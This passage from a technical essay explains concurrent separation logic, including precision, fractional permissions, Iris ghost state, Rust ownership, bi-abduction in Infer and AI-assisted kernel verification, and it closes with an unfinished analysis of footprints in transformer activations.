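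Gotsman, Berdine and Cook (2011), in *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic*, trace the problem to conflicting choices about how to divide the heap. In line 1 the cell goes to the lock, and in line 3 it stays with the thread. Each choice is fine by itself, but the conjunction rule combines them.

The usual fix is to require precise invariants. An assertion is precise if, for any values of the variables, at most one part of any heap satisfies it. When a thread releases a lock whose invariant is precise, only one part of the heap can go to the lock, so that part is the same in any two proofs about the same command.

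| Assertion | Precise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x ↦ 0 | yes | only the cell at x can satisfy it |
| the buffer's invariant I | yes | full determines whether it describes one cell or none |
| x ↦ 0 ∨ emp | no | the cell at x satisfies it, and so does the empty part |
| true | no | every part satisfies it |

The other repair is to drop the conjunction rule and allow imprecise invariants. O'Hearn conjectured that this would work, and Gotsman and colleagues proved it. Their result matters because automatic tools often infer imprecise invariants. For example, many tools use a simple definition of "a list from x to y" that lets the list pass through y and come back to it. Let x = 10 and y = 20, and suppose cell 10 holds 20, cell 20 holds 30 and cell 30 holds 20. Cell 10 alone is a list from x to y, but so are all three cells together. Vafeiadis (2011), in *Concurrent separation logic and operational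 semantics*, showed that one can also keep the conjunction rule and require precision only where a proof uses that rule.

### Proving the rules sound

O'Hearn tried for months to prove that the rules lead only to true triples, then in 2002 asked Stephen Brookes, an expert on the semantics of concurrency, for help. This was hard to prove because ownership exists only in the reasoning about a program. A running computer has one heap, with no record of which thread owns which cell.

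In 2004, Brookes finished a proof that any program proved in the logic has no data races and satisfies its triple. He represents each thread by its possible sequences of actions, such as reading a cell or taking a lock, and gives these sequences two meanings. In the global meaning, actions change the whole heap, as they do on a real machine. In the local meaning, a thread has only its own part of the heap. When the thread takes a lock, its part gains the memory described by the lock's invariant. When it releases the lock, its part loses the memory that the invariant then describes, and precision ensures that there is only one way to choose that memory. The main step of the proof shows that, if a program has no data races, every run of the whole program decomposes into local runs of its threads.

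Vafeiadis (2018), in *CSL soundness*, mentions a flaw in this proof that concerns the conditions on variables. Other proofs have since confirmed that the approach is sound. Vafeiadis checked one with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, for rules under which threads may share heap cells but not variables that change. (The buffer would have to keep c and full in the heap.) In this proof, every command is safe for zero steps. A command with its own heap h is safe for n + 1 steps if, for every heap h_J that satisfies the lock's invariant and every separate heap h_F that belongs to other threads:

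1. the next step does not cause a memory fault on h · h_J · h_F;
2. after that step, the heap is h′ · h_J′ · h_F, where h_J′ satisfies the invariant and h_F is unchanged;
3. the rest of the command, with h′ as its own heap, is safe for n steps.

If the command has already finished, h must satisfy the postcondition. The definition includes the frame h_F, so it is another case of "baking in" the frame rule. Precision matters here because if more than one h_J′ could satisfy the invariant, two proofs about the same step might divide the new heap into h′ and h_J′ differently.

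### Sharing cells that threads only read

In the logic so far, each cell has one owner, so two threads can't read the same cell without a lock. This is stricter than necessary, since reading changes nothing. John Boyland suggested dividing the permission for a cell into fractions, and *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic* (Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues, 2005) added the idea to separation logic. The assertion x ↦½ 7 means "I hold half the permission for the cell at x, and the cell contains 7". A thread can hold any fraction greater than 0 and up to 1.

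| Command | Fraction needed |
|---|---|
| read the cell | any |
| write to the cell | 1 |
| free the cell | 1 |

Permissions for the same cell combine if they agree about its contents and add up to at most 1. The earlier rule that x ↦ 7 * x ↦ 7 is false still holds, because 1 + 1 is more than 1. But x ↦ 7 is equivalent to x ↦½ 7 * x ↦½ 7, so two threads can each take half:

    {x ↦ 7}
    {x ↦½ 7  *  x ↦½ 7}

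    {x ↦½ 7}                    {x ↦½ 7}
    y := [x] − 1          ∥     z := [x] + 1
    {x ↦½ 7 ∧ y = 6}            {x ↦½ 7 ∧ z = 8}

    {x ↦½ 7  *  x ↦½ 7  ∧  y = 6 ∧ z = 8}
    {x ↦ 7  ∧  y = 6 ∧ z = 8}
    dispose(x)
    {emp  ∧  y = 6 ∧ z = 8}

A thread with half the permission can't write to the cell, because if it wrote 5, the other thread would still hold x ↦½ 7, which would now be false. A thread can read the cell with any fraction of the permission, whether 0.1 or 0.9. The fractions are used only to check that every share has come back. Once both threads have finished, the program has the whole permission again and may free the cell.

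Fractions work well when the program's structure shows where threads split and rejoin. Other programs keep a count of current readers and let a thread write when the count reaches zero. Bornat and colleagues use counting permissions for these programs. A central permission records how many read permissions have split off from it and allows writing only when all of them have returned.

They also found it difficult to extend permissions from single cells to recursive data structures. For example, if the definition of a tree gives only ½ permission to each cell, the star between the subtrees no longer guarantees that they are disjoint, because two half permissions to the same cell can combine. A "half tree" may therefore be a dag with shared nodes.

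### Abstract predicates and fictional separation

Permissions don't have to be about cells. Parkinson and Bierman (2005), in *Separation Logic and Abstraction*, introduced abstract predicates, whose definitions only the module that declares them may use. Their example is a pool of database connections. Let pool(p, d) mean that p is a pool for database d, and let conn(c, d) mean that c is an open connection to it. A program takes a connection out of the pool and later puts it back:

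    {pool(p, d)}                c := getConn(p)   {pool(p, d) * conn(c, d)}
    {pool(p, d) * conn(c, d)}   freeConn(p, c)    {pool(p, d)}

A program that returns a connection to the pool and then tries to use it fails verification, because it no longer has conn(c, d). The connection is inside pool(p, d), but the program cannot open that predicate to get it. The predicates also prevent a program from returning a connection to a different database's pool. The hypothetical frame rule hides a single, fixed piece of memory per module, whereas a program can create any number of pools.

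The star between two abstract predicates need not stand for a division of the heap, because other code never sees how the predicates are defined. Suppose a module stores a set of numbers in a linked list, and two threads each own the right to add or remove one number. To remove 7, a thread may have to walk past the item for 5 and change its link, so the operations on 5 and 7 have overlapping footprints in the heap. But whether 5 is in the set is a separate fact from whether 7 is. If the module's implementation protects the list properly, its specifications can join these facts with a star. This is called fictional separation, an idea that O'Hearn's review attributes to Philippa Gardner and others. Later work showed that a simple version of concurrent separation logic can express rely-guarantee reasoning, an older method built around interference between threads.

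### A shared counter in Iris

Some memory cannot be divided at all. Suppose two threads each add 1 to the same cell, and we want to prove that it ends up containing 2:

    c := cons(0)
    incr(c) ∥ incr(c)
    y := [c]

Let incr add 1 in a single indivisible step, as processors can. Both threads write to the cell, so fractions do not help. We could give the cell an invariant such as "c contains some number", but then we could not prove what the final number is. A stronger invariant, "c contains 0, 1 or 2", has the same problem, and we could not even prove that adding 1 preserves it, because the cell might already contain 2.

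Each thread needs a record of what it has done so far. Like the ghost fields in Dafny, this ghost state exists only in the proof. Iris, the framework for separation logic in the proof assistant Rocq, lets people define their own kinds of ghost state, with rules for how pieces combine. For the counter, we can use two kinds of piece:

    Total n      all contributions add up to n
    Mine q k     I hold the fraction q of the contributions,
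                 and my part adds up to k

They obey these rules:

    split or join    Mine q k * Mine q′ k′   =   Mine (q + q′) (k + k′)
    compare          Total n * Mine 1 k   implies   n = k
    update           Total n * Mine q k   may become   Total (n + 1) * Mine q (k + 1)

There is only one Total, and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1. The invariant connects the ghost state to the real cell:

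    ∃n.  c ↦ n  *  Total n

In Iris, a thread may use the memory in an invariant for one indivisible step, provided that the invariant is true again afterwards. The program starts with Mine 1 0 and gives each thread Mine ½ 0. The proof for one thread is then:

    {Mine ½ 0}
    {Mine ½ 0  *  c ↦ n  *  Total n}              // open the invariant
    incr(c)
    {Mine ½ 0  *  c ↦ n + 1  *  Total n}
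    {Mine ½ 1  *  c ↦ n + 1  *  Total (n + 1)}    // update the ghost state
    {Mine ½ 1}                                    // close the invariant

The thread does not know n, since the other thread may or may not have run already. It only knows its own contribution. If thread 2 happens to go first, the state changes as follows:

| After | Cell c | Total | Thread 1 holds | Thread 2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
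| (start) | 0 | 0 | Mine ½ 0 | Mine ½ 0 |
| thread 2 adds 1 | 1 | 1 | Mine ½ 0 | Mine ½ 1 |
| thread 1 adds 1 | 2 | 2 | Mine ½ 1 | Mine ½ 1 |

When both threads have finished, their pieces join to form Mine 1 2. The program then reads the cell. The proof opens the invariant for this read, and the "compare" rule gives n = 2.

Without the fractions, the proof could show that there are two contributions of 1, but not that there are no others. The update rule must also change a thread's contribution and the total together, because if a thread could raise its contribution alone, the contributions would no longer add up to the total. In general, a ghost update must be compatible with every piece that other threads might hold, much as the locality condition requires a command to leave every possible frame unchanged.

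### Operations that take several steps

Operations on real data structures rarely happen in one indivisible step. A queue operation may read several cells, try to change one, and start again if another thread changed it first. The operation can still appear indivisible to the rest of the program. A data structure is linearizable if each operation behaves as if it took effect at a single moment between its call and its return.

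Linearizability is awkward to use in proofs with preconditions and postconditions. Iris therefore has logically atomic specifications, which let a proof open an invariant around a whole operation, as if the operation were a single step. With such a specification, the counter proof above would still work if incr were a loop that retries until it succeeds.

Earlier work had shown that a data structure with a logically atomic specification in Iris is linearizable. Zhang, Gregersen and Tassarotti (2026), in *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic*, proved the converse, that every linearizable data structure has such a specification. Iris therefore has all the rules these proofs need. Their proof records all calls and returns in an invariant and uses linearizability to decide when each operation took effect. This moment can depend on later calls and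 returns, so a choice that fits the record so far may turn out to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues solve this with prophecy variables, ghost state that records in advance what each call will return. They checked the result in Rocq and used it to derive specifications for several queues, including one used in practice from Meta's Folly library.

### Ownership in the compiler

The proofs described so far require people to write at least the specifications and invariants. A type system can enforce simpler ownership rules automatically at compile time. Ownership types, which David Clarke, John Potter and James Noble introduced in 1998, give each object an owner and reject references that bypass the owner. In the original system, an object keeps the same owner for life, so the types cannot express a transfer like the one in the buffer example.

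The programming language Rust allows transfers. Each value has one owner, and assigning the value or passing it to a function usually moves it to a new owner. Here is the first thread of the buffer example in Rust, with tx as the sending end of a channel between threads:

    let x = Box::new(7);      // allocates a cell that x owns
    tx.send(x).unwrap();      // moves the cell into the channel
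    println!("{}", x);        // error: x no longer owns the cell

The compiler rejects the last line for the same reason that the proof rejected a write after put(x).

Code can also borrow a value without taking ownership. At any time, a value can have either one mutable borrow or any number of shared borrows, but not both. The three forms of access roughly match assertions in separation logic:

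| In Rust | What the holder may do | Similar assertion |
|---|---|---|
| the value itself | read, write, pass it on or free it | x ↦ v |
| mutable borrow (&mut) | read and write until the borrow ends | x ↦ v, which the holder must give back |
| shared borrow (&) | read until the borrow ends | x ↦ v with a fraction less than 1 |

Some code, including parts of Rust's standard library, cannot follow these rules. Programmers mark this code "unsafe", which lets them use operations that the compiler cannot check. The safety of an ordinary Rust program therefore depends on whether the unsafe code in its libraries behaves properly.

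In 2018, Ralf Jung and colleagues addressed this in RustBelt, which uses Iris to interpret each Rust type as a separation logic assertion about what a value of that type owns. A function's type then becomes a specification. For safe code, the type checker's rules guarantee that the function meets it. For a library with unsafe code, someone has to prove this by hand, and RustBelt contains such proofs for several standard libraries. Safe programs that use only verified libraries then have no memory faults or data races. The theorem covers only a simplified core of Rust.

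O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, consider the same boundary for Cogent, a language in which each changeable value has only one usable reference at a time. This lets people reason about a Cogent program as if its data never changed, while the compiled program updates memory in place. But Cogent programs can call functions written in C, which might break the rule. Let p be the set of addresses that such a function receives and p′ the set that it returns. The function must meet three conditions:

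- It frees every address that is in p but not in p′.
- Every address that is in p′ but not in p was free before the call.
- Every address in neither set keeps its contents.

O'Connor and colleagues show that a single triple implies all three. Its precondition is a star of ℓ ↦ – for every address ℓ in p, and its postcondition is the same for p′. For example, if p contains 10 and 20, and p′ contains 10 and 30, the triple is

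    {10 ↦ – * 20 ↦ –}  f  {10 ↦ – * 30 ↦ –}

Cell 20 is missing from the postcondition, so the function must have freed it. Cell 30 must have been free before the call. Otherwise we could use the frame rule to add 30 ↦ – to both sides, and the postcondition would contain cell 30 twice. Any other cell can be part of a frame, so it stays the same.

### What programmers give up

Strict ownership also rules out many safe programs. O'Connor and colleagues note that a simple uniqueness type system would reject a program that passes a function both an array and a reference to one of its elements, even if the function only reads them. Such a system also cannot express data structures with a lot of internal sharing.

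Rust is more flexible, but Xu, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *System Capybara*, give a short program that it rejects:

    let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
    let log_length = || println!("{}", v.len());
    log_length();
    v.push(4);        // error
    log_length();

The function log_length holds a shared borrow of v until its last call, so the program cannot change v before then. Yet there is only one thread, and printing the length before and after adding an item is harmless. Programmers can restructure such code or use special cells that check borrows at run time. With these cells, a mistake causes a failure when the program runs instead of a compiler error.

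System Capybara is designed to avoid this drawback in Scala, a language whose programs share data freely. A function's type records which resources the function may use and whether it only reads them. The compiler enforces separation only where an operation requires it. The equivalent of the program above is therefore legal, but running log_length in parallel with the push is an error. A procedure can also declare that it consumes an argument, as when it merges two buffers and reuses their memory. The compiler then rejects any use of the old buffers after the call, including indirect use through functions that refer to them.

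Xu and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that programs in the core language never use freed memory or free it twice, and have no data races. In their proof, the resources in a type stand for a footprint, the set of locations that the code may read, write or consume. But the approach gives weaker guarantees for ordinary sequential code, where a Scala programmer who writes to a buffer may still change what another reference to it reads. Rust's stricter rule prevents this.

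## How far has local reasoning let verification scale?

Rust's compiler checks ownership automatically, but it mainly rules out memory errors and data races. Separation logic can prove much more about a program, but doing so takes more effort. Its uses range from automatic tools that look for memory bugs in millions of lines of code to detailed proofs about systems of a few thousand lines.

### Inferring specifications

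Smallfoot, the first verification tool for separation logic, needs a person to write the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and then tries to build the proof. Given these annotations for the buffer example, it can show that the program has no memory faults or data races. Later tools inferred the annotations themselves. SpaceInvader, an academic tool, verified pointer safety in Linux and Windows device drivers of up to 10,000 lines. Microsoft used a related tool, SLAyer, to find tens of memory errors in Windows drivers.

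These tools began at a program's entry point and followed its calls, sometimes analysing the same procedure several times. This took too much computation for companies with tens of millions of lines of code. Analysing each procedure separately would take less, but the tool would then need a precondition for each one. O'Hearn recalls that in 2008, Cristiano Calcagno asked what kept SpaceInvader from handling millions of lines. O'Hearn answered that people had to supply the preconditions, and proposed that a tool infer them as approximations of the procedures' footprints. Calcagno, O'Hearn, Dino Distefano and Yang then built such an analysis around a problem called bi-abduction.

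The analysis steps through a procedure with an assertion A about the current heap. Let B be the precondition of the next command. A may describe cells that the command does not need, and it may lack cells that the command does need. Bi-abduction means finding both differences at once:

    A  *  anti-frame   implies   B  *  frame

The anti-frame is the missing memory, and the frame is what is left over. Take the program that builds a two-cell loop:

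    [x] := y
    [y] := x

The analysis starts with emp, as if the program needed no memory at all.

| Next command | A (current heap) | B (needed) | Anti-frame | Frame | Heap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [x] := y | emp | x ↦ – | x ↦ – | emp | x ↦ y |
| [y] := x | x ↦ y | y ↦ – | y ↦ – | x ↦ y | x ↦ y * y ↦ x |

At each step, the tool adds the anti-frame to the precondition of the whole program and uses the small axiom for a write to update the heap. The result is

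    {x ↦ – * y ↦ –}
    [x] := y; [y] := x
    {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}

The frame rule justifies both steps, as it did in the earlier proof of this program. O'Hearn points out that the inferred precondition is more general than a handwritten one that requires both cells to contain 0 at the start.

A step can have more than one possible anti-frame. In the second step, it could instead be the assumption that x = y, because then the cell at x is the one that the write needs. The program is safe in that case too, and the single cell ends up holding its own address, but the triple above does not cover it because the star excludes x = y. "False" is a possible anti-frame at every step because it implies anything, but no caller could satisfy it. The tool therefore has to look for small anti-frames that callers can supply.

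The same method works for procedure calls. Suppose the two writes form a procedure link(x, y), and another procedure calls it:

    make(z):
        w := cons(5)
        x := cons(0)
        link(x, z)

Just before the call, the heap is w ↦ 5 * x ↦ 0, and link needs x ↦ – * z ↦ –. The anti-frame is z ↦ –, and the frame is w ↦ 5. This gives

    {z ↦ –}  make(z)  {w ↦ 5 * x ↦ z * z ↦ x}

The analysis of make uses only the triple for link, not link's code. It also exposes a memory leak. If w is a local variable, no pointer to its cell remains after make returns, so the program can never free that cell.

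### Infer

Calcagno and colleagues published the algorithm in 2009 and a full version in 2011. They ran it on programs with hundreds of thousands of lines and on a part of Linux with 3 million lines, about 300 times the size of SpaceInvader's largest drivers. The tool found preconditions under which groups of procedures are free of memory errors, and its failed proofs pointed to possible bugs. It did not verify the 3 million lines, and it did not check whether Linux does what it should.

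Three of the four researchers founded a company, Monoidics, to develop the method into a tool called Infer, and Facebook bought the company in 2013. Facebook's programmers change a codebase of millions of lines thousands of times per day. Infer analyses each change and reports new problems as comments in the code review. It can use the triples of the procedures that the changed code calls, so it does not need the whole program. If a changed procedure still satisfies its old triple, the proofs about its callers remain valid. O'Hearn considers analysing changes separately even more important than handling large programs. Analysing the whole program for every change would usually be too slow, even if the running time grew only in proportion to the program's length.

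In 2019, O'Hearn reported that Infer caught thousands of bugs per month at Facebook before the code reached users. Mozilla, Spotify and Amazon Web Services also used it. Not all of these bugs were found using separation logic, because Infer had by then become a general framework for analyses that work procedure by procedure.

### Detailed proofs of small systems

Proofs that a system meets a detailed specification usually require a proof assistant and a person to guide it. The table lists four such projects, all of which used separation logic. (Coq is the former name of Rocq.)

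| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSCQ, a file system that survives crashes | 3,000 lines of C in a comparable unverified system | 31,000 lines of Coq, including the code | several person-years, including the framework |
| μC/OS-II, key modules of a commercial kernel | 1,300 lines of C | 216,000 lines of Coq | 5.5 person-years, including 4 for the framework |
| HMAC, message authentication in OpenSSL | 134 lines of C | 2,832 lines of Coq | – |
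| xv6, a teaching kernel similar to Unix | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines of Rocq | 102 days, with AI agents |

The proofs are much longer than the programs. Verifying HMAC took about 21 lines of proof per line of C, and verifying μC/OS-II took about 166. These ratios are a poor measure of how hard a program is to verify, because some totals include a reusable framework and the specifications differ. Even with the frame rule, someone still has to prove that each piece of code meets its specification.

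Reuse reduces the effort of verification. After building the framework for μC/OS-II, the team needed one person-year to verify the first module, about 400 of the 1,300 lines. The remaining 900 lines took six person-months, so the team was working about 4.5 times as fast. The company BlueRock (2026), which verifies C++ code in Rocq with Iris, uses reusable hints to automate routine steps. In one of its examples, these hints shorten a proof from 600 tokens to 83. BlueRock aims to let non-experts maintain such proofs and sometimes develop them.

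### A kernel verified as machine code

The xv6 proof is the most recent of the four and covers the most. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) uses a version of Iris for RISC-V processors. The proof is about the compiled kernel, so it does not assume the compiler is correct. It covers eight processor cores, interrupts, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures at any moment.

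The frame rule applies to registers in the same way as to memory. The procedure that takes a lock begins with an instruction that puts 1 into register a4. The instruction's specification mentions only a4, the program counter pc, and the fact that the instruction is in memory at that address. All other registers are part of the frame:

    {pc ↦ acquire * a4 ↦ v  *  a0 ↦ l * a5 ↦ w * ra ↦ r}
    li a4, 1
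    {pc ↦ acquire + 2 * a4 ↦ 1  *  a0 ↦ l * a5 ↦ w * ra ↦ r}

The proof can therefore go through the code on one core, one instruction at a time, even though other cores may act between any two steps. A general theorem then combines the proofs for individual cores into a statement about the whole machine.

Ownership also keeps programs out of the kernel's memory. While an ordinary program is running, an assertion called the user-mode invariant owns every byte that the program can access. Nothing else in the proof can own those bytes, so they cannot overlap with the kernel's data. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then show that every instruction the program might execute either preserves the invariant or passes control to the kernel. This result holds for all programs, including unverified ones.

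In one place, the proof uses the star to count memory cells. The code that loads a program calls "panic", which stops the kernel, if the program tries to use a certain address near the top of its address space. Even a malicious program file can never trigger this call, because the kernel would first have to allocate memory for all the addresses below that one, and the proof would then own more separate cells than the machine has.

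The top-level theorem guarantees that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages to the console. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that survive a restart. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

### Language models as proof writers

Kaashoek and Zeldovich had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications. They planned the framework, helped design the abstractions between its layers, and wrote prompts totaling about three times the length of their paper. Both had also worked on FSCQ, which took several person-years even though it was only a file system. The agents probably account for much of the difference in effort, but the xv6 kernel project could also build on Iris, which researchers have been refining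 since 2015.

Writing proofs suits language models because a small program, the proof checker, rejects every invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model makes things up, because the checker will force it to try again.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system tested on Iris. Aria gives Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and lets it choose its own approach. Rocq checks each attempt and, if it fails, returns the failing step and the remaining goal. The agent can try up to thirty times. Other checks stop it from adding axioms, leaving gaps or changing the lemma. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris and all 217 lemmas in the RustBelt proofs about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier systems had proved between about 12% and 48% of the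 theorems in their tests, which contained little concurrency or shared memory.

In these tests, people had already written the definitions and broken the theory down into lemmas known to be true. Human proofs of the lemmas had also been public for years, so the model may have seen them in training. *RAIN* (2026), which presents another agent for Rocq, reduces this second concern. Its tests included a collection of proofs published after the language model's release, and the agent still proved more than 90% of the theorems.

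Other projects have used language models on a much larger scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Distefano, who helped develop bi-abduction, is a co-author. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which call a library with large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB, not just those a fuzz test tries.

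The total size of the proofs is in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction. The xv6 project needed about 180 lines per instruction, but it proved much more than the absence of crashes. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the format's published standard.

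In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of agents to verify libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Their proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and show, for example, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy).

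| Project | What the proofs establish | Separation logic? |
|---|---|---|
| Aria | existing lemmas about Iris and Rust's standard libraries | yes, Iris |
| xv6 | the kernel keeps its invariants, and certain commands print only permitted output | yes, Iris |
| Anthropic and Theorem | test programs for 123 libraries do not crash on inputs under 64 MB | not mentioned in the announcement's summary |
| AlphaProof Code | security properties of Signal's protocol code | not mentioned in the abstract |

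All four projects show that proofs have become much easier to produce, but only Aria and xv6 are clear evidence about separation logic. The xv6 project suggests that local reasoning remains important even though agents can write long, repetitive arguments that no person would have the patience for. The xv6 team had agents available from the start and still chose concurrent separation logic, because considering every order in which eight cores and several devices might act would have been too cumbersome.

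### Why did the approach work?

In *Why Separation Logic Works*, Pym, Spring and O'Hearn argue that the logic works because an engineer's model of the machine is also a logician's model of the formal language. Programmers think of memory as a long row of numbered cells and of a pointer as the number of a cell. In separation logic, this same picture determines which assertions are true. The star expresses that separate pieces of memory can be combined into a larger one.

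Pym and colleagues think separation logic succeeded because it includes the programmer's idea of how a program runs and also has rules that a tool can apply automatically to one part of a program at a time. Hoare logic includes the same idea, but its proofs about pointers were too laborious to be practical. The frame rule and bi-abduction let Infer report errors while a programmer is still working on the code.

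The second half of this explanation has better support than the first. In his review, O'Hearn writes that the original picture of memory became less important over time as more abstract models took its place. In the counter example, "Mine ½ 1" does not correspond to any part of a computer's memory. Even for real memory, the simple picture is not always accurate. A processor core may delay its writes, so two cores that read the same cell can get different values. Owning the cell at a is then not enough to know what a read will return. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to introduce assertions that list the values a particular core might read. The frame rule still held after this change, which suggests it depends less on the programmer's picture than on being able to divide resources into parts.

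### Deciding what to prove

Bi-abduction can infer what memory a procedure needs, but not what the procedure is supposed to do. If a procedure should sort a list but reverses it instead, a tool can correctly infer that it needs a list and returns a list, and will not report an error. To catch the mistake, someone has to specify that the result should be in order.

Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this work by turning existing fuzz tests into specifications. This takes little effort because almost every program should run without crashing. But a library that returned the wrong answer would also meet such a specification, unless the test checked the answer. The Signal proofs needed about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor works, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude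 that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to specifying and modelling systems and choosing the right assumptions.

A proof can also be correct about a model that differs from the real machine. The xv6 project found a bug in the official RISC-V model that its proof relies on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the proof of a version of zlib did not cover Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, and fuzzing found a buffer overflow there.

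Anthropic's proofs have a related limit because they cover programs for RISC-V processors with a small C library called musl, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a larger one called glibc. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder it is to verify x86 programs that use glibc. Comparing two strings takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of musl but 316 in the version that glibc selected for Leip's processor. Leip's team proved, again in Lean, that every run of a small x86 program with glibc ends in a specified way if the run reaches the main procedure. The proof assumes one specific processor and no outside interference with the program.

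### Properties of the whole system

Some properties of a program do not follow from proving each part correct separately. Suppose one thread takes lock a and then lock b, while another takes b and then a. Each thread can satisfy its triple, but if each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, both wait forever. Concurrent separation logic in its basic form does not rule this out, because a triple only describes what is true if the program finishes.

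The xv6 theorem has the same gap. It limits what the system may print, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that every process keeps making progress. They point out that it is easy to run xv6 and see that it produces output, but this shows only that it works in those runs.

The proof shows that a program cannot write to the kernel's memory, but it does not rule out one process learning another's secrets, because information can also travel through resources that all programs share. For example, the theorem allows a command to fail when the machine runs out of memory. A program that sees such a failure learns something about how much memory the others are using, even if it never reads their memory.

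## What would count as a footprint in a neural network's activations?

Processes on the same computer can each have memory that the others never read or write. It is less clear whether the components of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can have anything similar, because they all read from and add to the same vectors of numbers.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. In each layer, 12 attention heads move information between tokens, and then an MLP of 3,072 neurons processes each token's vector separately. Each head or neuron adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at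 each position to predict the next token. Activations are the numbers that the network calculates for a particular text, using weights that are the same for every text.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream by applying its input weights to it and "writes" by adding a vector to it. A single neuron does the following:

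    x  becomes  x + g(r·x) w

Here x is the stream vector, r and w are the neuron's input and output weights, and g is a fixed function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with 0. The dot product r·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of r and x. If r = (1, 0, 0, 0), w = (0, 1, 0, 0) and x = (2, 5, 3, 7), the neuron reads 2 and changes x to (2, 7, 3, 7).

An attention head calculates a query from the current token's vector. It also calculates a key and a value from that vector and from each earlier one. It compares the query with every key to score each token, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. It then writes the result to the current token's vector.

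Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the stream to memory, because whatever a component writes there persists until another component removes it. They also note that heads can easily avoid interacting by writing to separate subspaces. (A subspace is the set of all vectors one can make by scaling and adding some given ones, like a line or plane through the origin.) Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it.

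These comparisons suggest that a component could have a footprint in the stream, as a procedure has one in the heap. There seems to be no published frame rule for activations, but work in neighbouring areas has similar rules. *Reasoning about Shared-Qubit Concurrency in Quantum Computing* (2026) uses subspaces as assertions about parallel quantum circuits. A subspace Y is invariant under a circuit C with precondition X if {X ∧ Y} C {Y} is true, and every assertion in one circuit's proof must be invariant under every step of the others. Older proofs about threads also had to rule out interference step by step. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) defines locality for the parameters of a learned system. If a calculation does not use part of the system, changing that part's parameters should not change the result.

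The locality condition applies to any separation algebra, so to define a footprint for activations, we need to decide what a state is and when two states are separate.

### When separate only means added

The simplest choice is to combine states by adding vectors. Addition meets all the conditions for a separation algebra, with the zero vector as the empty state, and any two vectors count as separate. A component always gives the same result for the same input, so the locality condition becomes an equation:

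    f(s + t)  =  f(s) + t    for all vectors s and t

Setting s to 0 gives f(t) = f(0) + t. A local component therefore adds the same vector, f(0), whatever the stream contains. Transformers have such constants, called biases, but a component that only adds a constant cannot respond to the text. The neuron above is not local in this sense, because it writes 2w when the stream is (2, 0, 0, 0) and 3w if we add the "frame" (1, 0, 0, 0).

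The same argument does not rule out writing to memory, because [x] := 4 causes a memory fault on the empty heap, and a fault there means locality does not constrain what the command does on larger states. A neuron runs on the zero vector without a fault, so under locality its result there would determine its result on every other vector.

### The frame of one neuron

A state therefore has to record which directions it covers, as a state of the Petri net had to record which places it covered. Let a state be a pair (A, a), where A is a subspace and a is a vector in A. Two states are separate if their subspaces are perpendicular, and we combine them by joining the subspaces and adding the vectors.

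Requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular also gives a separation algebra. Requiring only that they have no direction in common does not, because removing a state must leave only one possible remainder. For example, a horizontal line and any other line through the origin combine to give the same plane, but only one of those other lines is perpendicular to the horizontal.

Now let F be a subspace that might serve as a frame, and let A contain all the directions perpendicular to it. Any stream vector is then a + b, with a in A and b in F. Locality requires these two results to be equal:

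    run the neuron on a + b:          a + b + g(r·a + r·b) w
    run it on a, then add b:          a + b + g(r·a) w

Suppose g is not constant and w is not zero. If r·b were nonzero for some b in F, scaling b could change the neuron's input to any value, so the two results could not always be equal. So r·b must be 0 for every b in F. The neuron's own result, a + g(r·a) w, must also remain in A, so w must be in A.

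A set of directions is therefore a frame for the neuron exactly when r does not respond to them and w lies outside them, in the sense of having no part along any of them. In the example with four dimensions, this gives:

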